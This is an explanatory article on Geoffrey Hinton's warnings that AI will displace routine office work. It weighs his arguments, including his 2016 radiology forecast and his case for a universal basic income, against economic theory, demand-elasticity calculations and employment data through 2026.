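# Geoffrey Hinton on AI-driven unemployment and universal basic income

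## Who Hinton is and how his view of AI and jobs changed

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI systems possible. Since 2023 he has spent much of his time warning about those systems, including their effect on jobs. He expects AI to take over a large part of routine paid mental work, and he thinks the rich will collect most of the gains unless governments step in. In 2024 he said he had recommended a universal basic income to people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. He has since said it would not replace the dignity people get from work.

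Hinton studied psychology at Cambridge and then took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. He worked on neural networks, computer models built from layers of simple connected units, while a rival school preferred to write knowledge and rules into programs by hand. Training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's answers improve. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation, a way of working out how much each connection contributed to an error so that training can correct it. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest with a network named AlexNet. Google bought their small company the next year for $44 million, and Hinton spent the next decade working at both Google and the University of Toronto. He announced his resignation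 from Google in May 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he told the New York Times that he wanted to discuss "the dangers of A.I." without considering the effect on the company. In 2024 he and John Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that underlie machine learning with neural networks.

Hinton thinks the work most exposed to AI is what he calls "mundane intellectual labor", meaning routine mental work such as answering complaints, taking calls in a call center or doing a paralegal's document tasks. Some of this work takes training. Plumbing doesn't count, even when it is repetitive, because it is manual work.

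Technological unemployment is job loss caused by machines or software doing work that people were paid to do. A call center that replaces half its staff with software causes technological unemployment, but the national unemployment rate rises and stays higher only if those workers, or the people they beat to other jobs, cannot find work. Hinton claims both that AI will replace workers in particular jobs and that it will raise unemployment across the economy, and the second claim needs much more support.

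A universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no requirement to work. Both a dismissed call-center worker and the owner of an AI company would receive it, and the worker would keep it after finding a new job. Unemployment benefit, by contrast, goes to people without a job and usually stops when they find one.

### His statements on jobs, 2018 to 2026

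In 2018 Hinton was fairly relaxed about AI and employment. He disliked the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because it suggested a single robot that would suddenly be smarter than a person, and he did not expect that to happen. He expected AI systems to take over "more and more of the routine things we do." He said a future system would know a lot about what its user was likely to want, but "it's not going to replace you."

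Hinton still thinks routine tasks are most at risk, but he gave up the reassuring half of that view at about the time he changed his mind about the technology itself. He had believed that general-purpose AI was 30 to 50 years away, or more. In March 2023 he told CBS that it might be fewer than 20 years away and could bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution or electricity. On May 1, in the New York Times interview that made his resignation public, he worried that AI would in time upend the job market and take away more than "drudge work." His new worry about jobs seems to have followed from his new estimate of what machines would be able to do.

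From 2024 on he spoke of large losses, and he said so in many places:

- May 2024, BBC *Newsnight*: Hinton said he was very worried about AI taking many mundane jobs, and that he had advised people in Downing Street that a UBI was a good idea.
- June 2025, *The Diary of a CEO*, Steven Bartlett's podcast: a big rise in productivity ought to benefit everybody, he said in remarks that Tom's Guide quoted in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention*, but the people whom AI replaces "will be worse off."
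- September 2025, the Financial Times: he predicted massive unemployment together with a huge rise in profits.
- October 2025, Bloomberg: he said that AI companies would have to replace human labor to make money.
- Late 2025, Georgetown University, in conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders: he spoke of "massive unemployment caused by AI" and, according to Fore (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, granted that AI will create new jobs but did not expect nearly as many as it eliminates.
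- October 2026, the interview program *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*: he named plumbing as a reasonable choice of trade for about the next ten years.
- November 2026, in remarks that TechRadar reported in *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*: he warned that AI could create "a huge gap between rich and poor" and tear society apart.

That list omits two of his most prominent appearances in the autumn of 2026 because the published accounts of them are about other dangers of AI. Sanders called a Senate briefing for September 16 to discuss AI's "extraordinary dangers," as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. After the closed-door briefing, as Ma (2026) recounts in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, and he later said that senators had responded well to a comparison with how the Food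 and Drug Administration checks medicines. Speaking of machines that may outgrow human control, he said in the Guardian on October 13 that people were creating "alien beings" and had a couple of years to adapt.

Huxiu (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* ("The latest warning from Hinton, the 'godfather of AI'"), a long Chinese-language account of Hinton's *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* interview, says the case for plumbing rests on dexterity, because handling objects in real and awkward spaces is still much harder to automate than language or code. Hinton joked that AI would probably manage to host a podcast before it could do a plumber's job. He did not rank safe occupations. He thinks top-level creative work and work that relies on real human contact are also hard to automate for now, but he expects those limits to shift. He does not treat even empathy as a lasting human advantage, since in some medical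 tests people found an AI doctor's answers more patient and more empathetic than a human doctor's. Huxiu also argues that junior posts will suffer first, because beginners learn a profession through basic coding, sorting data and writing first drafts. That argument appears to be the outlet's own commentary, not Hinton's.

He also described how he now does research. He had returned to the wake-sleep algorithm, a method for training networks that he worked on about thirty years ago, and he discussed a half-formed idea about it with OpenAI's GPT. The model spotted a problem and proposed an experiment, which Hinton had it run on a small dataset. The result looked promising, the model recommended a larger dataset, and the new results came back within minutes. In the past he would have given the idea to a graduate student and waited about a week. He compared the experience to having a very clever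 graduate student.

This is one man's anecdote about a task that suits AI, because the whole experiment runs on a computer and the feedback is quick. Hinton still chose the question and judged whether the answer meant anything, and no student lost a place because of it. But the anecdote shows how much his view has changed since 2018. A week of a doctoral student's experiments is far from both "the routine things we do" and mundane intellectual labor. If AI can do that work, displacement may start with the routine jobs that Hinton usually talks about and then spread to more skilled ones.

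### How sure he is, and what his expertise covers

Hinton is less certain about AI's future than headlines about him suggest. At Georgetown, he compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, where a driver sees clearly for 100 yards but sees nothing at 200. "We can see clearly for a year or two," he told Sanders, but ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen." The comparison implies that being right about next year's AI is little reason to trust someone's predictions for the next decade. Hinton asked people to be very skeptical of all such predictions, including his own.

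Hinton's fog analogy, if taken seriously, limits how much confidence to place in several of his own statements. He said massive unemployment seems "very likely to a large number of people," which is softer than a flat prediction, and he gave no date. The claim falls within the range he thinks people can foresee if he meant the next two years, but not if he meant the 2030s. His advice about plumbing extends to the ten-year mark, where he says nobody can see anything. Fore also writes that Hinton considers it likely that, as Elon Musk predicts, most people will not have to work at all in less than 20 years. This is Fore's paraphrase, and it is hard to reconcile with the fog analogy.

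Politicians have been more willing than Hinton to give figures. Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that automation could displace nearly 100 million American jobs, a figure based partly on estimates from ChatGPT. Senator Mark Warner has said that unemployment among recent college graduates could reach 25% within two to three years. Warner's forecast may turn out badly wrong, but anyone can check it. Hinton warns of mass unemployment without estimating how large it would be, which makes his prediction harder to prove wrong but less useful to a government deciding how much money to set aside.

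His warning about jobs is also separate from his better-known warning that AI may take control from people. He puts the chance that this will lead to human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly could still put a call center out of business, so a person can accept either warning and reject the other.

Critics who attack his record mix up the two. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a New York Times podcast that "all of his predictions have been wrong," and called the extinction figure unscientific. Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*,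 Wood (2026) likewise reports him saying that the experts are guessing at the odds of losing control.

This is a reasonable defense of the extinction warning, because even a small and poorly known probability is enough to justify precautions when the loss would be final. It is a weaker defense of his warning about jobs. People lose jobs over months and years, statisticians count the losses, and governments can change course as the data come in, so it is fair to ask whether the losses Hinton describes are happening. He has also not always limited himself to describing risks. His 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists was a prediction about a specific occupation.

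Hinton knows as well as almost anyone alive what neural networks can learn to do. He backed them when much of the field did not, and the success of AlexNet and chatbots has supported his judgment. He still underestimated how quickly they would advance, and has cut his forecast from 30–50 years to fewer than 20. He has written or co-written more than 200 peer-reviewed publications on machine learning, memory, perception and symbol processing, but he is not a labor economist.

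That matters because knowledge of AI can help establish what software is able to do, but a forecast about employment depends on more than that. Suppose that software can answer a customer's complaint as well as a person can. The effect on jobs still depends on how quickly companies adopt it, whether a cheaper service attracts so much more business that they keep their staff anyway, and whether the people they do let go find other work. Economists study these questions, and the answers have differed from one industry to another. Hinton was making a claim about the last question when he told Sanders that the new jobs would not come close in number to the old ones, and the prediction of mass unemployment depends on that claim.

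Economists who expect new jobs to appear rely partly on the history of earlier machines, which left plenty of tasks that people could do better. Whether AI will leave enough such tasks depends partly on what it can learn, and Hinton's opinion on that still deserves real weight. If AI could learn a newly created job as fast as a displaced worker could, the historical record would be a poor guide, and Hinton's doubts about the new jobs would be at their strongest. But he told Sanders that he cannot see further ahead than a year or two.

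## Why he expects AI to replace routine office work

Hinton explained why he doubts that new jobs will make up for the lost ones in June 2025, when Steven Bartlett interviewed him on *The Diary of a CEO*. He did not set his case out formally, but his answers, in the transcript that The Singju Post published, amount to four steps:

1. With an AI assistant, one person can do the mundane intellectual labor that several people did before.
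2. In most jobs, demand will not grow enough to keep all of those people busy.
3. Employers will therefore need fewer people.
4. New jobs will not absorb the people they let go, because AI could do most of the new jobs as well.

Hinton's example of one person doing the work of several is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to spend 25 minutes reading each letter, thinking about it and writing a reply. Now she scans the letter into a chatbot, checks the draft and occasionally asks for changes, which takes five minutes. She can answer five times as many letters, so Hinton concluded that the service needs "five times fewer of her," though he did not say that it had cut anyone. More generally, he said a person with an AI assistant might do what ten people did before.

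Bartlett put to him the popular saying that AI won't take your job, but a human using AI will. Hinton agreed but doesn't find it comforting, because for many jobs it means that one person using AI replaces several others.

Hinton thinks AI is like the machines of the industrial revolution, which dig ditches so much better than people that nobody can make a living digging with a spade. Routine mental work, he said, is becoming like strong muscles, which are "not worth much anymore." He contrasted AI with cash machines, the standard counterexample to the claim that automation eliminates jobs. When banks installed them, many tellers kept their jobs and moved on to more interesting work.

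Hinton made exceptions for plumbing, health care and very skilled work. Plumbing is safe for now because AI is bad at handling physical objects. Fontes quotes him in *‘Godfather of AI’ thinks tech won’t hurt plumbers* calling it "a good bet" for that reason, and naming paralegals among the people who would not be needed for very long. In health care, he expects AI to make workers far more productive, but he thinks patients would use more care. Very skilled people keep their jobs because AI can't yet do what they do, though he did not say which skills he meant or how many people have them.

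Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also expects health care jobs to survive, but his reason is that patients wouldn't want a robot nurse (Burleigh, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe*). Hinton's reason doesn't depend on patients preferring people, and he doubts that empathy will remain a human advantage.

Hinton thinks none of these exceptions is permanent. When asked what would be left once machines had replaced intelligence as well as muscle, he said some kinds of creativity might last for a while. He thinks nothing would be left after superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything. He guessed that superintelligence was 10 to 20 years away but said it could be 50.

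### How demand affects the number of jobs

Hinton called health care "elastic" and said most jobs are not. Economists call demand elastic when a one percent fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than one percent.

A short calculation shows how much depends on it. The calculation is an illustration, not Hinton's own. Suppose AI lets each worker produce m times as much, and the price falls in proportion, to 1/m of its old level. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers now buy m^e times as much. Each worker also produces m times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of m^e ÷ m, which is m^(e−1). In the niece's case m is 5, and an office that started with 100 people would end up like this:

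| Elasticity (e) | Work demanded, compared with before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 times | 45 |
| 1 | 5 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224 |

Complaint letters probably belong near the top of the table. People complain because something went wrong with their care, and it makes no difference to them what the reply costs the health service. (AI might still increase the number of complaints, since patients have chatbots too.)

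Hinton's health-care example belongs in the third row. If doctors became five times as efficient, he said, "we could all have five times as much healthcare for the same price." Five times the care for the same total spending is an elasticity of exactly one, so the number of doctors stays the same. He offered health care as a hopeful exception, but it would create new jobs for doctors only if demand were more elastic than that. He may think it is, because he also said there is almost no limit to how much health care people can absorb. However, he was talking about care that costs the patient nothing, and an insurer or a government still has to pay for it.

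The table assumes that prices fall as fast as productivity rises, which makes job losses look smaller, because wages are only part of what most services cost. If wages make up half the cost and the other half doesn't change, a fivefold gain in productivity cuts the price by 40%, not 80%. With an elasticity of one, the office then needs about 33 people instead of 100, and the elasticity would have to be above 3 to save every job. If the company keeps the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and the office needs 20 people whatever the elasticity. The table also leaves out growth in demand unrelated to price, such as an aging population's need for care. Counting that growth would raise the number of workers needed in every row, so leaving it out makes Hinton's case look stronger.

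In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen examined how automation affected employment in the American cotton, steel and car industries. In each industry, productivity rose for decades, while employment first grew and then shrank. Bessen attributes this to demand, which was elastic at first and became less so. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, and each fall in price led them to buy much more. Weaving mills automated 98% of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers rose. Once people had plenty of clothes, lower prices no longer increased sales enough to offset the labor saved, and further automation cut jobs.

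Cash machines fit the same account. Bessen found that the average city bank branch went from about 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened about 43% more of them in urban areas. Together, these changes imply roughly 93% of the original number of tellers, so demand for branches made up for most of the loss.

Hinton's argument assumes that demand for most office work will stop growing as the price falls, as demand for cloth did once people had enough clothes. He offered no data for this, and said only that most jobs, "I think, are not like" those where demand keeps growing. He is probably right about complaint letters. Paralegal work is harder to predict, because many people who can't afford legal help today might buy it at a fifth of the price. Clients may also resist the change for a while. Fontes quotes a senior partner at the law firm Simmons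 & Simmons saying that clients "don't completely trust" AI and want people on complex, high-stakes work.

### Whether AI would create new tasks for people

Even if Hinton is right about demand in most occupations, unemployment wouldn't necessarily rise across the economy. Customers who pay less for one thing have money left to spend on others, which somebody has to produce. People also find new kinds of paid work.

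Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed this second point into a theory in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks in which people have the advantage also appear (the reinstatement effect). They estimate that in the United States the two effects roughly balanced in the four decades after the Second World War, but that after 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed. The theory therefore gives economists a reason to expect new work, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be enough.

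Hinton accepts that earlier technologies created jobs, but he thinks AI is different. He asked Bartlett what the new jobs would be if AI can do "all mundane human intellectual labor." A farm laborer replaced by a machine could take an office job, because the machine could not read. If AI learns office work in general, it will also be able to do any new office work.

This is the strongest part of his argument, but it depends heavily on the word "all." A person can still compete with AI by being cheaper. A company might own AI that could do a new task and still hire a person, because it makes more money using its computers for something else. But this is a better reason to expect people to keep their jobs than to expect them to keep their wages. If running the AI costs two dollars an hour, few employers will pay a person twenty for the same work.

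The two sides disagree about whether new tasks like the niece's will last. She checks a chatbot's letters because she can still catch mistakes that it makes. If the checking still needs her in ten years, Acemoglu and Restrepo's account fits her office well. But if the next model checks its own letters reliably, her new task will have lasted only a few years, and the five minutes she spends on each letter will shrink toward zero. The m^(e−1) formula fails at that point because it assumes that every extra letter still takes some of a person's time. If letters take no human time, more demand for them creates no jobs, however elastic that demand is.

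Evidence about how long new tasks last would therefore do the most to settle the dispute. Economists could follow the jobs that companies create around AI and see whether people still hold them a few years later. They could also check whether workers who lose routine office jobs find others at similar pay, and whether AI can't do those jobs or just hasn't taken them over yet. Some of these workers could become plumbers or nurses, but that takes years of training, and nobody knows how many extra plumbers the public would pay for.

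### The radiology forecast

In 2016, Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

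The ten years have passed, and the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to an estimate by Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. According to one recruiting site, 7,469 radiology posts were open in May 2026, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*, cites a projection that the workforce will grow by another 26% to 40% by 2055.

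Hinton was more accurate about what the software would be able to do. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each image for risk, and most of the low-risk images then went to only one radiologist. Blackstone (2026) recounts in *AI Reads First* that radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms. The full results came out in The Lancet in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

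Cutting readings by 44% lets each reading cover about 1.8 times as many women. A screening program invites women on a fixed schedule, so demand hardly responds to the cost of reading, and by the formula above the program would need only 56% as much of radiologists' reading time. This reduction is what Hinton's argument predicts, but it applies to one narrow task. The saving would be smaller in countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram. Other tools save no time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every finding it flags to see which are false.

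Radiologists kept their jobs for several reasons besides the limits of the software. They consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Demand for care rose because Americans got older and more of them had health insurance. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists with software would lose that income. And nobody has settled who is responsible when software misses a tumor.

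Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. This explanation defends his forecast about software better than his advice to stop training radiologists, because a hospital that followed the advice would lose doctors who also do work unrelated to images and who could check the software. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues that doctors can't safely hand a task to a machine unless they understand the task well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

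### Huang's objection

Jensen Huang used the radiology forecast against Hinton in September 2026, on the New York Times podcast where he dismissed all of Hinton's predictions. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, Huang argued that AI takes over the tasks that make up a job while the job's purpose remains. In his example, a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and look after patients, and reading scans is one of the tasks. When AI sped up the reading, he said, hospitals handled more cases, earned more money and wanted more radiologists.

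Huang had made the same case to startup founders in July. He said the extra demand comes from hospitals' backlog of patients and software companies' backlog of ideas, so both will use AI to do more work with more people. Huang's company sells the chips that most AI runs on, so he benefits if people believe this, but his argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

Huang overstated what Hinton had said. Kuai Keji, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Huang recalled a forecast that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years. Hinton had forecast that AI would do better than radiologists, and therefore advised that we stop training them. Huang thinks Hinton was wrong about the jobs but accepts that the software surpassed radiologists. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that computer vision became superhuman around 2019 or 2020, in remarks that appear in Healthcare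 Economist's *With AI, why do we still have radiologists?* (2026).

The distinction between tasks and purpose explains why an occupation can survive automation, but not how many people will work in it. The purpose of the niece's job is to give patients a decent answer to their complaints. That purpose remains after AI drafts the letters, but one person can now do the work of five. Huang's argument that an occupation will grow as well as survive depends on the backlog, which is demand that gets met when the work becomes cheaper or faster. He and Hinton therefore agree about the mechanism, and even about health care. They disagree about how many other jobs resemble those in health care, and neither has produced a count.

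Huang has a better point about the harm that wrong predictions can do. Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that Huang said alarming predictions could frighten young people away from college. Radiologists take years to train, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, today's shortage would be much worse.

Hinton's failed 2016 forecast about radiologists gives people good reason to discount any date he puts on the disappearance of another occupation, such as paralegals. He predicted what would happen to the doctors based only on what the software would be able to do, and left out demand, insurance rules and the rest of the job.

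Radiology is weaker evidence against the argument Hinton made in 2025, in which he takes demand into account and exempts health care because of it. He can't count radiology as a success for that argument either, since it was already clear by 2025 that radiologists were still employed. Radiologists are also unusually protected from technological unemployment, because they hold licenses, insurers require their signatures and patients are waiting for them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 radiologic technologists short, but technologists position patients and operate the scanners, and Hinton expects that kind of hands-on work to last. People who answer complaints have no protective license and no backlog of customers who would buy more replies at a lower price, so their jobs are a much better test of his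 2025 argument.

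## Who gains from AI, and what jobs and profits show so far

If one person with a chatbot can answer the letters that five people used to answer, the business saves four salaries, and Hinton expects its owners to keep the money. He told the Financial Times in September 2025 that rich people will use AI to replace workers, and that this will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer." *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026) quotes him adding that this is not AI's fault, saying "that is the capitalist system." In October 2025, he told Bloomberg that the problem lay in "how we organize society."

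By November 2026, Hinton was describing two possible outcomes. In Huxiu's translation of his Guardian interview, he says people will find out within about ten years whether they can manage AI's risks and reach "radical abundance." If they fail, he expects mass unemployment and a huge gap between rich and poor.

Owners don't necessarily keep the savings from automation. A company that cuts four of its five letter-writers can keep their pay as profit, but a competitor with the same software can undercut its prices, and then customers gain. The AI company may also raise its price, or the remaining worker may bargain for more. A publicly funded health service, like the one that might employ Hinton's niece, has no shareholders, so the savings could go to patients or taxpayers.

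His claim that most people will get poorer is also stronger than his claim that profits will rise. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income, a labor share of 60%. AI then raises national income by 30%, while the labor share falls to 50%. Workers now receive $65 and owners receive $65 instead of $40. The owners did far better, but workers as a group still gained. If income had grown by only 10%, workers would have received $55 and lost. With that fall in the labor share, the break-even point is growth of 20%. (Most workers could still lose in the first case, if a few highly paid people collected the extra $5.)

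### Whether the investment can pay off without replacing workers

Hinton also infers from the cost of AI that companies must be planning to replace people. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reports that Bloomberg asked him whether the spending could pay off without destroying jobs. "I believe that it can't," he said. He was more cautious when he talked to Sanders in November 2025, leaving room for other sources of revenue. In remarks Fortune quotes, he said that selling AI that does workers' jobs more cheaply would be "one of the main sources of money" for the roughly trillion dollars going into data centers and chips.

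A year later he apparently said that mass unemployment would be an unintended result of AI company leaders trying to make huge profits. The account is third-hand, from an AI-generated article on Sina Finance that cites a report by the technology site InfoQ from November 25, 2026, so his exact words are uncertain. The idea is compatible with what he told Bloomberg, because a company can plan to sell software that replaces its customers' staff without wanting millions of people out of work. But if the companies are "betting on" replacement, as he says, they should expect unemployment to follow.

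When Hinton spoke to Bloomberg, analysts expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to spend $420 billion on capital projects in the next fiscal year. If a worker costs $80,000 a year, that would pay 5.25 million workers for a year, or about 3% of the jobs on US payrolls. The spending plans then grew, and in February 2026 Bloomberg put the four companies' total for that year at about $650 billion, enough for 8.1 million workers. These comparisons are rough illustrations, not forecasts, and Hinton did not make them.

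It would be a mistake to read either number as a count of jobs that AI has to eliminate. Employers won't buy AI that costs as much as the person it replaces, and AI companies have other things to sell. If a company needs revenue R, gets a share s of it from replacing workers, and charges a fraction p of each worker's annual cost w, it has to replace sR ÷ (pw) workers. For R of $420 billion and w of $80,000:

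| Share of revenue from replacing workers | Price of AI, relative to the worker's cost | Workers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.25 million |
| 100% | 25% | 21 million |
| 10% | 25% | 2.1 million |
| 10% | 100% | 0.5 million |

The low price of AI makes Hinton's argument look worse for workers, because an AI company that charges less has to replace more of them to earn the same amount. Revenue from other sources reduces the number it has to replace. If employers paid $350 a month for AI for each of 100 million workers who keep their jobs, AI companies would take in $420 billion a year. An employer would break even if AI helped an $80,000 worker get about 5% more done. Whether it would then employ 5% fewer people depends on demand for what they produce, so the size of the investment in AI isn't enough to determine whether jobs will be lost.

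The calculation also assumes that a year's investment must be earned back within a year. If the chips and buildings last five years on average, $420 billion works out at $84 billion a year, the cost of about a million workers. But if companies spend $420 billion every year, after five years they will be using up that much equipment annually, and they also have to pay for electricity and staff.

Hinton argues that AI companies have a strong motive to sell replacements for workers, but their investment may not pay off. HSBC estimated that OpenAI would not make a profit until at least 2030 and might need more than $207 billion to support its growth, according to Fore. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, notes that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had not yet made a net profit when it went public in November 2026, although it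 had committed $1 trillion to infrastructure. She compares its investors to those of the dotcom boom.

### Call centers and paralegals

Hinton says AI can already replace call-center workers, so job losses should show up there early. Revelio Labs, which estimates employment from online career profiles and other public data, found a small decline. Its report *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide call-center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

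That decline reverses more than a decade of growth, but it is far smaller than "five times fewer." Call centers still employ about 95 people for every 100 they employed at the peak. Some countries are still hiring. The Philippine industry association told the Straits Times that its contact-center and business-processing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy, and its figure includes back-office work as well as calls. Still, the two findings are compatible if companies in rich countries are cutting staff at home and sending some of the remaining work abroad.

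Revelio also tracked people who left. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This is useful evidence on Hinton's doubt that displaced workers will find new jobs. Many do, but often in another occupation that AI could take over next.

Official US figures show no collapse in jobs for paralegals, Hinton's other main example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 376,000 paralegals and legal assistants in 2024 and projected little or no change by 2034. It expected the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5% over the same decade. These projections predate the AI systems of 2026, and the Bureau generally assumes that technology changes occupations gradually, an assumption Hinton disputes.

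### Unemployment, layoffs and missing jobs

Mass unemployment has not arrived. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). It was 3.7% in May 2023, the month Hinton's resignation from Google became public.

But the unemployment rate could miss a lot of harm. The government calculates it from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households and counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and either looked for it in the past four weeks or expect to return from a temporary layoff. A graduate who gives up looking doesn't count as unemployed, and neither does a call-center worker who takes a worse job. So a low rate is much better evidence against mass unemployment than against Hinton's claim that most people will become poorer.

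Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in a typical month. Goldman also estimated that building data centers had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. These jobs outnumber the layoffs, but few dismissed office workers can move straight into them, and many will end when the data centers are finished.

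Companies' explanations for their layoffs are not very reliable. An executive may prefer to blame AI instead of weak sales. Jensen Huang called the story linking AI to job losses "just too lazy," according to CTV News. Other executives have reason to keep quiet about AI. When Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs in October 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy attributed them to "culture." Four months earlier, as Ma points out, Jassy had told staff to expect a smaller corporate workforce because of efficiency gains from AI. Goldman's total could therefore be too high or too low.

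It also leaves out people whom companies never hired. A company that needs fewer letter-writers can choose not to replace those who leave. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tried to measure this loss in a November 2026 report, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. They found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired, and name AI as a possible cause.

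The estimate assumes that white-collar hiring would have kept growing at its old pace without AI, which may not be true. Many technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and higher interest rates then made expansion more expensive. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganized their offices around it. *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* (Ma, 2025) cites an analysis with the same problem. It found that job openings fell by roughly 30% after ChatGPT came out, but openings had peaked in the spring of 2022, months before the release.

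### Young workers

Payroll records give stronger evidence, because researchers can compare people who work for the same employer. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, makes this comparison using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The records cover millions of workers through July 2025. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones after late 2022. Employment fell among young software developers and customer service workers, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Pay changed little.

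The 13% figure comes from comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs within the same companies. If a company cuts all its hiring because sales are bad, the cut affects both groups alike and doesn't change the result. But the method can't rule out every other cause. For example, a software company might stop hiring junior programmers because it hired too many two years earlier, yet keep hiring salespeople.

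The Yale Budget Lab found that AI had little effect on the economy as a whole. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues used the government's household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. They compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of office computers and the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster this time, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release, and the share of people working in occupations highly exposed to AI had stayed about the same.

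Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a similar conclusion for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours hardly differed from those of other workers. The researchers ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

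Both results are compatible with the Stanford one. People aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they can lose a lot of jobs without changing a national average much. The Stanford result fits Hinton's argument best, since beginners do much of the routine work. But all three studies use data from 2025 or earlier. A finding that chatbots saved Danish workers 3% of their time is weak evidence about the effects of AI systems that can complete a day's work alone.

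### Profits and the labor share

Workers' share of output in the United States has fallen, which is consistent with Hinton's prediction. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers in the nonfarm business sector received 53.8% of the sector's output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Corporate profits rose that quarter by $166 billion at an annual rate, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimate.

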